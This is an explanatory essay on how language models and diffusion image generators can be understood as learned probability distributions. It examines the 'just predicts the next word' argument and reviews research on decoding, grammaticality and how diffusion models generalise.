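# Generative AI as sampling from learned probability distributions: what the description captures and what it misses

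## The description and the argument built on it

Generative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound and video. People usually explain how it works with some version of the probabilistic description. In this description, a model takes an input, such as a question, and assigns a probability distribution to the possible outputs. A further step then draws one output from that distribution. The model learns the probabilities through training, which adjusts it until it fits a large collection of existing examples.

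A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. A loaded die, for example, might have a probability of one half for the six and one tenth for each of the other faces. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is like a die with many thousands of faces, each marked with a token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities change with every throw because they depend on the context, which is all the tokens available to the model at that point.

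The description goes by many names. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, teaches a plain version, in which a language model given "Mary had a little" assigns a high probability to "lamb", much as a person would. "Next-token predictor" can be equally neutral. Other wordings imply a judgment. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) collects several from journalists, critics and researchers, including "glorified autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" and "the average of the internet, edited for tone". Several of these terms had a more specific meaning when they were introduced than they do now. Emily Bender and colleagues coined "stochastic parrots" in 2021 as shorthand for a broad critique that covered the size of the models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text, as well as the claim that models stitch words together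 without reference to meaning.

Some of this language now appears in rules for authors. Lin quotes the Association for Psychological Science, which warns in its policy that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Anyone can check that warning against a model's outputs. The association and the publisher SAGE also state that such systems cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking, which is a much larger claim and needs an argument to support it.

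### From counting vowels to predicting words

Engineers describe language models as probability distributions because that is what they set out to build. The project is more than a century old.

In 1913 the Russian mathematician A. A. Markov reported on the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, which he had sorted by hand into vowels and consonants. American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013) gives the figures. Markov counted 8,638 vowels, so a letter picked at random is a vowel with a probability of about 0.43. If each letter were independent of the one before, the text would contain about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but it contains only 1,104. These counts imply that a vowel follows another vowel about 13% of the time and follows a consonant about 66% of the time, so knowing even one letter greatly improves a guess about the next. Markov wanted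 to show that the law of large numbers also covers events that depend on one another. He was in a feud with another mathematician, Pavel Nekrasov, who had tried to derive free will from that law.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, treated a source of text as a stochastic process, a system that emits symbols one at a time with probabilities that may depend on the symbols already emitted. He generated samples using progressively more of the statistics of English. With 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, the sample began "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When each letter depended on the two before it, he got "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS". With whole words, each dependent on the previous one, the sample began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Shannon noticed that the samples were coherent over about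 twice the span of text that their probabilities took into account, and he concluded that a sufficiently complex stochastic process would represent a text source satisfactorily.

Shannon also set meaning aside on the first page, writing that messages often have meaning but that the engineering problem does not depend on it. The description has left meaning out ever since because of the problem he chose, not because he looked for meaning in a statistical model and failed to find it.

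The linguist Noam Chomsky thought statistical models were hopeless for grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) retell his 1957 objection in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order are both nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. Chomsky argued that since presumably nobody had ever uttered either, a statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English.

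The objection has real force against a table of counts, which is what language models were for decades. An n-gram model stores how often each possible next word followed each short run of words in its training text. Most researchers used sequences of three words, so the model predicted each word from the two before it. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) explain in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that when a combination is missing from the training text, such a model falls back on a shorter run. In effect, it produces new sentences by "gluing" together short, overlapping pieces of old ones. Longer runs soon become unmanageable, since ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10<sup>50</sup> combinations. Even so, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) at Google, in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained on up to two trillion tokens and stored up to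 300 billion n-grams.

Bengio and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. The network learned a short list of numbers for each word (30, 60 or 100 in the experiments), and words that play similar roles ended up with similar lists. A training sentence such as "The cat is walking in the bedroom" could then raise the probability of "A dog was running in a room", although the two sentences share no pair of adjacent words. Like the table, the network gave a probability for every word in the vocabulary. It predicted better than the best n-gram models on two collections of text, but fluent output took longer to achieve. Futrell and Mahowald quote the phrase "consistent street forests" from the output of a leading 2011 network.

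### Inside a language model

The first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer), which OpenAI released in 2018, is small enough to serve as a worked example, and current language models still follow its outline. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes its design.

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed when people use the model. The network computes in stages called layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which differ from one input to the next.

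GPT's software cuts a text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of a later one, weighted by relevance, and a second operation then works on each vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". The vector for "it" starts the same as in any other sentence, and attention to "class" can make the vector specific to this sentence. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule chooses one token, the software appends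 it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

Training begins with pretraining, which CSET sums up as guessing, checking and updating. For example, the network receives "Mary" and computes probabilities for the next token. An algorithm compares these with the actual next token, "had", and adjusts every parameter slightly to make "had" more probable. The process then repeats with "Mary had". Radford and colleagues trained a model this way on more than 7,000 unpublished books; developers now use trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably.

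Post-training turns a base model into something like a chatbot. Developers train the model on chosen examples of good answers, and then on human preferences or other rewards. The first GPT had a more modest stage after pretraining. Radford and colleagues used labelled examples to adapt the model to one task at a time, and beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. Both kinds of later training change the same parameters that pretraining set, so a chatbot's learned distribution, the probabilities it assigns after all this training, is no longer simply a fit to existing text.

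### Four premises and a conclusion

Describing this machinery does not establish whether a model can reason. People who criticize a model by saying "it only predicts the next word" rely on further steps, which they seldom write out. The full argument is as follows.

1. *Form.* For each input the model fixes a probability distribution over outputs, and one output is a draw from it.
2. *Origin.* Training fitted that distribution to a body of data.
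3. *Mechanism.* A system fitted in this way works by surface statistics, meaning regularities in which tokens or pixels occur together, without reference to what they stand for.
4. *Reach.* Such a system can only recombine what its data contain.

The conclusion is that the system imitates, and neither reasons nor understands.

Few authors assert all four premises. Many people who call a model a next-token predictor mean only the first two, form and origin. CSET, for example, teaches both and then adds that there is more to the models than next-word prediction. Mechanism and reach belong to what Millière and Buckner call the deflationary account, which attributes language models' abilities to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. They cite Bender et al. and Kambhampati et al. among the critics who point to the models' architecture, training and spectacular failures.

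For an n-gram model, the premises about mechanism and reach are true. Its designers built a table of which words follow which, and the model can only recombine pieces of its training text. It is harder to say how much of this applies to a neural network that produces the same kind of output. The network of Bengio and colleagues learned its word vectors in training, and the format of a trained network's output doesn't reveal the method that produced it. The premise about form rules out very little anyway, since even a pocket calculator satisfies it by assigning probability one to the correct sum.

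Millière and Buckner call the jump from origin to mechanism the redescription fallacy. The fallacious argument is that because pretraining minimises errors in next-token prediction, the model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. They object that this inference ignores post-training and treats the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, as a complete account of what the trained system does. Both objections seem right, but they only remove a bad reason for accepting the mechanism premise. A particular model may still get its answers from shallow regularities, so Millière and Buckner want controlled experiments and studies of what happens inside the network.

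The premise about reach has a crude version and a careful one. The crude version says that models store their training text and reproduce it. The ideal case is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, later nicknamed "Blockhead", which holds a conversation by looking up replies in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner reject this account of language models, which memorise some passages word for word but have a limited capacity to do so, and also produce text that is absent from their training data.

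In the careful version of the argument, the sceptic accepts that models produce new text but holds that they only interpolate, succeeding on tasks close to their training examples and failing unpredictably on tasks further away. The main evidence is that a superficial change in the wording of a problem can make performance collapse. This is a serious position, but it depends heavily on what counts as close. The claim is strong and testable if closeness means shared wording, but it is compatible with almost everything people call reasoning if any two problems that can be solved by the same method count as close. The word "recombine" is vague in the same way, since it applies even to an English novel, which recombines 26 letters.

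### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin treats the slogans as folk theories, informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology. Both researchers and laypeople hold such theories. Lin accepts that each slogan is partly true, then identifies the different things it conflates.

| Misconception | Grain of truth | What it runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Base models learn by next-token prediction | The training objective and the deployed system |
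| They are the average of the internet | Pretraining fits a distribution over continuations of text | The learned distribution and a particular sample |
| They just memorise their training data | They reproduce some passages verbatim | Memory in the parameters, in the context and in outside storage |
| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | The parameters stay fixed in use, but products may store data separately | The same three kinds of memory |
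| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate, removable filters | Changes to the parameters and filters outside the model |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at tasks and agency |

The top two rows bear most directly on the probabilistic description. A deployed system has been through post-training as well as pretraining, and it may have a search engine, a database or other software attached. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected Codex, an older OpenAI model, to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This is good evidence that the training objective is a poor guide to what a product can do. But a sceptic can answer that the databases supplied the knowledge, so the result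 is weak evidence about the mechanism premise.

The slogan "average of the internet" confuses a distribution with its average. Rolls of a fair die average 3.5, a number that no single roll can show. Lin blames bland chatbot prose mostly on product choices, such as decoding rules that favour the most likely tokens and post-training that rewards generic phrasing. The numbers offered in support do not support this well. One is a gain in GPT-4's factual accuracy when it could draw on search results, which has little to do with blandness. Lin's article also includes a more relevant study, in which readers judged AI-assisted stories more creative individually, but the stories became more alike as a group. Ordinary use therefore does tend to produce similar writing, even if the mathematics does not require it.

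Lin also concedes that language models are next-token predictors "at the mechanistic level". This is a larger concession than Lin needs to make, because next-token prediction specifies what goes into the network and what comes out, while the mechanism premise is about the computation in between.

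## What a language model's probability distribution is

The form premise (each input fixes a distribution, and the output is a draw from it) covers both the model and the software around it, but it fits the model better. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software then chooses one. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, illustrates the model's part with a page of a Harry Potter novel that breaks off after "he was at a loss to know how to". Kontorovich's rough guesses for the next word are 20% for "destroy", 7% for "find" and 0.003% for "sandwich".

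### From the next token to whole texts

Next-token probabilities are enough to fix the probability of any text, however long. The link is the chain rule of probability, in which the bar means "given":

*P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …, *w*<sub>T</sub>) = *P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*w*<sub>T</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>T−1</sub>)

Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.001 as the first token of a text, "had" 0.2 after "Mary", and "a" 0.3 after "Mary had". The probability that a text begins "Mary had a" is then 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.00006. A special end-of-text token allows for texts of different lengths. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the probabilities of all finite texts add up to one only if generation is certain to reach this token eventually.

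Because the chain rule is exact, a next-token predictor also defines a probability distribution over whole essays and conversations. The phrase "it only predicts the next word" is therefore somewhat misleading. The probability of "an" at a given point in a sentence equals the total probability of every continuation that begins with "an", so it depends on which words are likely to follow.

### From scores to a chosen token

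The network's last step is to turn one vector, its summary of the context, into a probability for each token. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. The network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token a score called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

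*p*(token) = *e*<sup>logit of the token</sup> ÷ sum of *e*<sup>logit</sup> over all tokens

Given the context "The cat sat on the", a model with a vocabulary of only four tokens might assign them logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Raising *e* to each logit gives 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the third column.

| Candidate | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.5, top two only |
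|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.881 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.119 |
| roof | 0 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0 |
| moon | −1 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0 |

Temperature is a setting that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to 4, 2, 0 and −2, so "mat" becomes 7.4 times as probable as "sofa" instead of 2.7 times. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, though every other token keeps some probability at any temperature above zero. At very high temperatures, the four tokens become almost equally likely.

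Truncation removes tokens. Top-*k* sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones. Nucleus sampling, or top-*p*, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. With a share of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.5, it keeps "mat" and "sofa", whose probabilities total 0.982. The software then rescales these probabilities to add up to one, as in the last column. At temperature 1, the same rule would also have kept "roof".

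Chance enters only at this point, when the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "mat" if the number is below 0.881 and "sofa" otherwise. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities. The random number carries no information about language. Every earlier step is deterministic, so the same parameters and context always give the same logits. Two users who type the same question can get different answers because the software drew different random numbers for them, even though the network computed the same probabilities for both until their texts diverged.

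Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it involves no random draw. With temperature or truncation, the output is drawn from an altered version of the model's distribution. The form premise therefore needs to be amended to account for both cases. Greedy decoding can be described as sampling from a distribution with all its probability on one token, but any deterministic process, including a pocket calculator's arithmetic, can be described as probabilistic in the same way.

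Aboulalaâ also shows that generated text is a Markov chain, the kind of process Markov studied in Pushkin's vowels. The chain's state is the entire window of text the model can take into account. A window of 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10<sup>19,247</sup> states, so calling the text a Markov chain is correct but rules out very little.

### The language, the corpus and the model

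Writers often use the letter *P* for three different distributions, which Aboulalaâ takes care to separate. Call them *L*, *C* and *M*.

- *L* is the law of the language: how often each possible text occurs among everything people write. Nobody knows it.
- *C* is the set of frequencies in the training corpus. Developers could count them.
- *M* is the learned distribution, which the trained network computes.

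Training is meant to bring *M* close to *L*, but it can only compare *M* with *C*. Theorists usually treat the corpus as independent draws from *L*, which is a rough approximation. Developers typically join articles into one long stream and cut it into blocks, so neighbouring blocks often come from the same article and are not independent. The network also generally cannot represent *L* exactly, so unlimited data would bring it only to the closest distribution it can represent.

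Training follows maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the corpus as probable as possible. The chain rule makes that probability a product of very many small factors, so developers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They minimise the loss, also called the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *M*(next token | context) over the corpus. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

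The same loss comes out of a different starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For the corpus and the model it is

*D*(*C* ‖ *M*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log [*C*(*x*) ÷ *M*(*x*)] = Σ *C*(*x*) log *C*(*x*) − Σ *C*(*x*) log *M*(*x*)

where the sums run over texts *x*. The term Σ *C*(*x*) log *C*(*x*) doesn't contain *M*, so training cannot change it. The rest is the average of −log *M*(*x*) over the texts of the corpus, which the chain rule breaks up into next-token terms. Making the corpus as probable as possible and making this divergence as small as possible are therefore the same task.

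The divergence is not symmetrical. *D*(*C* ‖ *M*) weights each text by its frequency in the corpus, so the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for a text in the corpus approaches zero. A text that the corpus lacks has zero weight, however probable the model makes it. The reverse divergence, *D*(*M* ‖ *C*), would be infinite if the model gave any probability to a text outside the corpus. Aboulalaâ concludes that the choice of *D*(*C* ‖ *M*) is what allows models to produce new text, and is also part of why they produce plausible falsehoods.

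Softmax assigns every token a probability above zero whatever the loss is, so no text is impossible for the model. Giving probability to unseen texts raises the loss indirectly, because probabilities add up to one and less is left for the texts in the corpus. A network flexible enough to represent any distribution would minimize this loss at *M* = *C*, where it would reproduce the corpus frequencies exactly and generate nothing new. The loss permits sensible probabilities for unseen texts, but they have to come from the network.

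A language model has to supply probabilities for texts that never appear in its training corpus, which are nearly all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10<sup>470</sup> possible texts of a hundred tokens. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which contain at most 15 trillion different passages of that length, or about one in 10<sup>457</sup> of the possible texts. A table of corpus frequencies would give all the others a probability of zero.

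An n-gram model only partly solves this problem. It gives a probability of zero to any combination of words missing from its counts, unless its designers smooth the table by moving a little probability to such combinations. The chain rule multiplies probabilities, so a single zero gives the whole text a probability of zero. A neural network doesn't need smoothing. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, points out that it can produce distributions for sequences absent from its training, as the network of Bengio and colleagues already could.

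A hundred lists of 50,000 numbers are enough to determine the probability of one text. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so a different text needs different lists, and Aboulalaâ is wrong to write that a hundred lists determine the probabilities of all 10<sup>470</sup> texts. Only the network's parameters determine all of them. The origin premise, that training fitted the distribution to data, is true of *M*, but the data directly constrain only a very small part of it.

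### Why the most probable text is rarely the one wanted

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a sentence can open with "A", at probability 0.6, or "The", at 0.4, and that the most probable next token has a probability of 0.5 after "A" and 0.9 after "The". Greedy decoding chooses "A" because it is more probable, which leads to a two-token sequence with a probability of 0.30. Starting with "The" would have led to one with a probability of 0.36. Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial texts and extending the most probable of them. Engineers developed it for tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output.

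Even in translation, a perfect search for the most probable output can make the result worse. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a slow but exact search for the neural translation models of the time. They found that beam search had missed the most probable output for more than half of the sentences. That output was often empty, so beam search's failure to find it had kept a serious fault in the models from reaching users.

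Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made the classic measurements for open-ended writing in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year, the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule. They calculated the perplexity of each set, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 12 tokens.

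| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, share of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more predictable than human writing and often got stuck in a loop, because each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of another. One beam-search continuation repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced text that was too unpredictable and drifted into nonsense, because it sometimes selected implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if such tokens have a combined probability of only 3% at each step, a text of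 500 tokens is almost certain to include one, and that token then becomes part of the context for everything after it.

Human text lay between these extremes. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly departs from the most predictable word. Statistics alone also explains why a random draw almost never yields the most probable text. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 0.00003. Exactly 90 heads comes up about 13% of the time, because about 17 trillion different sequences contain 90 heads. Information theorists call such sequences typical, and ordinary text is typical in the same sense.

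Picking the most probable text is the right policy only if a nearly perfect answer is no better than a completely wrong one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead samples many texts and chooses the one most similar, on average, to the rest.

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why truncation works well in practice. They prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a probability above zero in the true distribution, *L*. On this account, truncation repairs errors in the model's distribution, *M*. One known source of these errors is that the vector summarising the context has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits cannot take every combination of values.

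Temperature and nucleus sampling remain the norm in 2026, according to Aboulalaâ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set a default temperature of 1.0 for developers who use their models. DeepSeek reports using 0.6 on its own website and recommends staying between 0.5 and 0.7 to avoid endless repetition at lower temperatures and incoherence at higher ones, the same faults GPT-2 had. The settings inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not public, and several leading models now accept only their default settings.

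### Typical, grammatical and true

A probability of 0.7 for a token is, in Aboulalaâ's words, "an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition". Aboulalaâ defines *L* by relative frequencies in the totality of text, but almost any context longer than a few dozen tokens has occurred once or never, so there is no useful record of what usually follows it. The probability therefore makes sense as an estimate of how often people would continue with that token if many of them had written the same words up to that point. Post-training changes this meaning by moving probability towards answers that earn rewards.

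On either reading, high probability means that a text is typical. A common misconception can be very typical, and the training loss does not measure whether a statement is true. Typical text is not always grammatical either, and linguists have argued at length over what a model's probabilities reveal about its grammar.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested this with variations on simple sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". They replaced "cold water" with "cold beer" (fine but less frequent), "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (grammatical but odd) or "cold laptops" (grammatical but nonsensical). They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, for 50 items in each condition and compared it with that of the base sentence. They reasoned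 that if surprisal gauges grammar, "water cold" should stand out.

Leivada and colleagues first tested four models, then extended the test to eight, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In all eight, the ungrammatical sentences were more surprising than the "cold beer" kind, but the "cold laptops" kind was more surprising still. The odd but grammatical "cold tears" kind was statistically indistinguishable from the ungrammatical kind in seven models and more surprising in the eighth.

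The result is solid within its limits, but the title claims too much. The models did separate ungrammatical sentences from ordinary ones. The test shows that the probability of a whole sentence cannot be used on its own to identify grammatical errors. There was little reason to expect that it could, since grammatical sentences about unusual things, such as craving cold laptops, are also rare. Leivada and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one kind of grammatical error, and that putting an adjective after its noun is normal in Spanish and other languages the models may have learned.

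Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) work out what to expect instead in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They were replying to earlier articles by members of Leivada's group, but their argument applies equally to the newer test. They treat the probability of a sentence as the probability that someone wants to convey its message, multiplied by the probability that the message is then worded exactly that way, including any errors. A grammatical sentence can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message is unusual enough. GPT-2, for example, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

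It follows that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences only when the message is the same. Hu and colleagues tested this and related predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time (chance is 50%), even after they corrected the scores for length and word frequency. Within matched pairs, which differ in little besides the error, the grammatical version scored higher about 80% of the time. The gap in scores also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found the two sentences.

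In their revised paper, Leivada and colleagues reply that matched pairs build the answer into the test. They compare it to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder with a life-satisfaction questionnaire. If one of two people is known to have the disorder, the lower score is probably that person's, but a low score alone cannot diagnose anybody. The analogy is fair, and it rules out judging whether a sentence is grammatical from its probability alone. But Hu and colleagues don't propose to do that, and both groups find the same overlap in the unpaired data.

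They disagree about what a model has learned when it passes a matched pair. It may have learned a rule about English word order, or it may give "water cold" a low probability simply because the phrase is rare. Both would produce the same gap in surprisal, so neither result affects the mechanism premise.

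## Image, audio and video generators

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and anyone who runs the model can read these probabilities. Most image generators return only the image, with no probability attached. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers. The form premise, that an output is a draw from a distribution, still holds in a weaker sense. The same prompt gives different images on different runs, and some kinds of image appear more often than others. Those frequencies form a probability distribution even if nobody can calculate it.

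Some image and audio generators represent pictures or sound as tokens and produce the tokens one at a time, as a language model does. Many others use diffusion, which never lists the possible outputs.

### How diffusion works

A diffusion model is a network that developers train to remove noise from data and then run on pure noise. Aboulalaâ sets out the steps for images. The same steps work for sound and video once they are written as lists of numbers.

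The first step needs no learning. Software adds a little random noise to every pixel of a training image and repeats this many times, often 1,000, until only static is left. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, and adding Gaussian noise repeatedly has the same effect as adding a larger amount once. The software can therefore jump straight to any step *t*:

*x*<sub>t</sub> = √*a*<sub>t</sub> × *x*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>) × *ε*

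Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the clean image, *x*<sub>t</sub> the noisy one and *ε* the noise. The number *a*<sub>t</sub> falls from 1 at the start to almost 0 at the end, on a schedule the developers choose. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 and the noise drawn for it is −0.3. When *a*<sub>t</sub> is 0.25, the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.3, or about 0.14.

To train the network, the software picks an image, a step and a fresh draw of noise, and combines them with this formula. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training lowers the squared difference between that estimate and the actual noise *ε*, averaged over images, steps and draws.

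Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, so the network cannot recover the noise exactly. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of all the possible noise, weighted by how probable each possibility is. This average is the link to probability, through the score function. At any point *x*, the score is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the logarithm of the probability density fastest. (Pixel values vary continuously here, so theorists use density, which is probability per unit of volume.) For noisy images, the score is

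score(*x*<sub>t</sub>) = −(average *ε* given *x*<sub>t</sub>) ÷ √(1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>)

A network that estimates noise well has therefore learned the score, even though it never computes a probability. The score is much easier to learn than the density. A density must total one over all possible images, which requires dividing by a sum that nobody can compute. That sum is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the direction in which the density increases.

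Generation runs the process backwards. The software starts from static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats until it reaches a clean image. The original version also adds a little fresh noise at each step, while a later version adds none, so the starting static determines the whole image. For text-to-image systems, developers train on captioned images and also give the network a numerical encoding of the caption, so each prompt has its own distribution of images.

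### Models that can be sampled but not read

Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, are easy to sample from but provide no way to calculate how probable a given image is. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image in a single pass. A second network classifies images as real or generated, and training adjusts the generator to make this classifier fail. This training doesn't involve maximum likelihood.

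A variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling described in 2013, generates an image from a short random code. Many codes could produce the same image, and adding up their contributions to get the image's probability takes too much computation. Training instead raises a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, so developers don't get its exact value. Diffusion models are usually trained with a simplified form of a similar bound.

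Diffusion also works for text. In masked diffusion, software hides a random share of the tokens in a training text, and the network predicts all the hidden ones from those that remain. Generation starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. In 2025, LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, was competitive with an ordinary language model of the same size. Fluent text therefore doesn't require left-to-right prediction, and explanations of language models based on predicting the *next* word apply to only one of several designs.

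### A perfect diffusion model would only copy

The premise that training fitted the distribution to data holds for all these models. But the data alone do not determine what a model generates. This is especially clear for diffusion models, because theorists can write down the exact solution to their training problem.

For a finite set of training images, the best possible estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images themselves. Each weight is the probability that the noisy image came from that training image:

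weight of image *i* ∝ *e*<sup>−*d*<sub>i</sub>² ÷ 2(1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>)</sup>

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the distance from the noisy image to training image *i* scaled by √*a*<sub>t</sub>. Take a dataset of two images with one pixel each, valued 1 and −1, and a noisy pixel of 0.14. When *a*<sub>t</sub> is 0.25, the image valued 1 has a weight of 55%. Late in generation, when *a*<sub>t</sub> is 0.96, the same noisy value would give it 99.9%. The process feeds on itself, because the training image with the most weight pulls the picture closer, which raises its weight further. The end result is always an image from the training set.

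Kamb and Ganguli (2024) conclude in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality must come from the network's failure to reach its training objective. A language model that fitted its corpus perfectly would also produce nothing original. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) notes that unlimited data would remove this problem, because the exact solution to the training objective would then be the true distribution. Real datasets are far too small for this, since the number of images needed to rule out copying by the exact solution grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

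Missing the exact solution explains little by itself, because a network could miss it in countless ways, most of which would produce rubbish. An explanation also has to show why real networks miss it in a way that produces convincing new pictures.

### What the network contributes

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested how much the particular training images matter. They took photographs of faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, and drew two sets with no image in common. They trained a separate network on each set, then had both networks generate images from the same random noise.

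When each training set had 1 to 100 images, the two networks each reproduced their own training images. With 1,000 images per set, the outputs resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble anything in either set. The result also held for pictures of bedrooms and for a second network design.

A hundred thousand images are far too few to determine an arbitrary distribution over so many pixels. The networks must therefore have inductive biases, which are restrictions that the architecture and training procedure place on what a network learns. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks removed noise by preserving wave-like patterns that run along contours and across smooth areas, and suppressing the rest. This works well for photographs but less well for other images. A network trained on pictures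 of plain disks, for example, kept some of these patterns where the best method would have removed them.

They also rearranged the pixels of every face in the same scrambled order. This loses no information, since anyone who knows the order can undo it, but the network was substantially worse at removing noise from the scrambled faces. I think this is the most telling result in the paper, because the statistics of the two datasets differ only in how the pixels are labelled, so the difference in performance has to come from the network.

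The agreement between the two networks is limited evidence because both had the same architecture, and a shared bias would lead them to make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether the learned distribution is correct. They also don't formally define the class of wave-like patterns. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports their account for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, but reports that transformers, the other main architecture for diffusion, do not appear to share the bias.

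In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained different versions of one convolutional design, the U-Net, on the same 1,000 faces and had them generate images starting from the same static.

| Version of the network | Images it generated |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
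| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Faces without sharp detail |
| Circular padding | Images that ignore where features belong |

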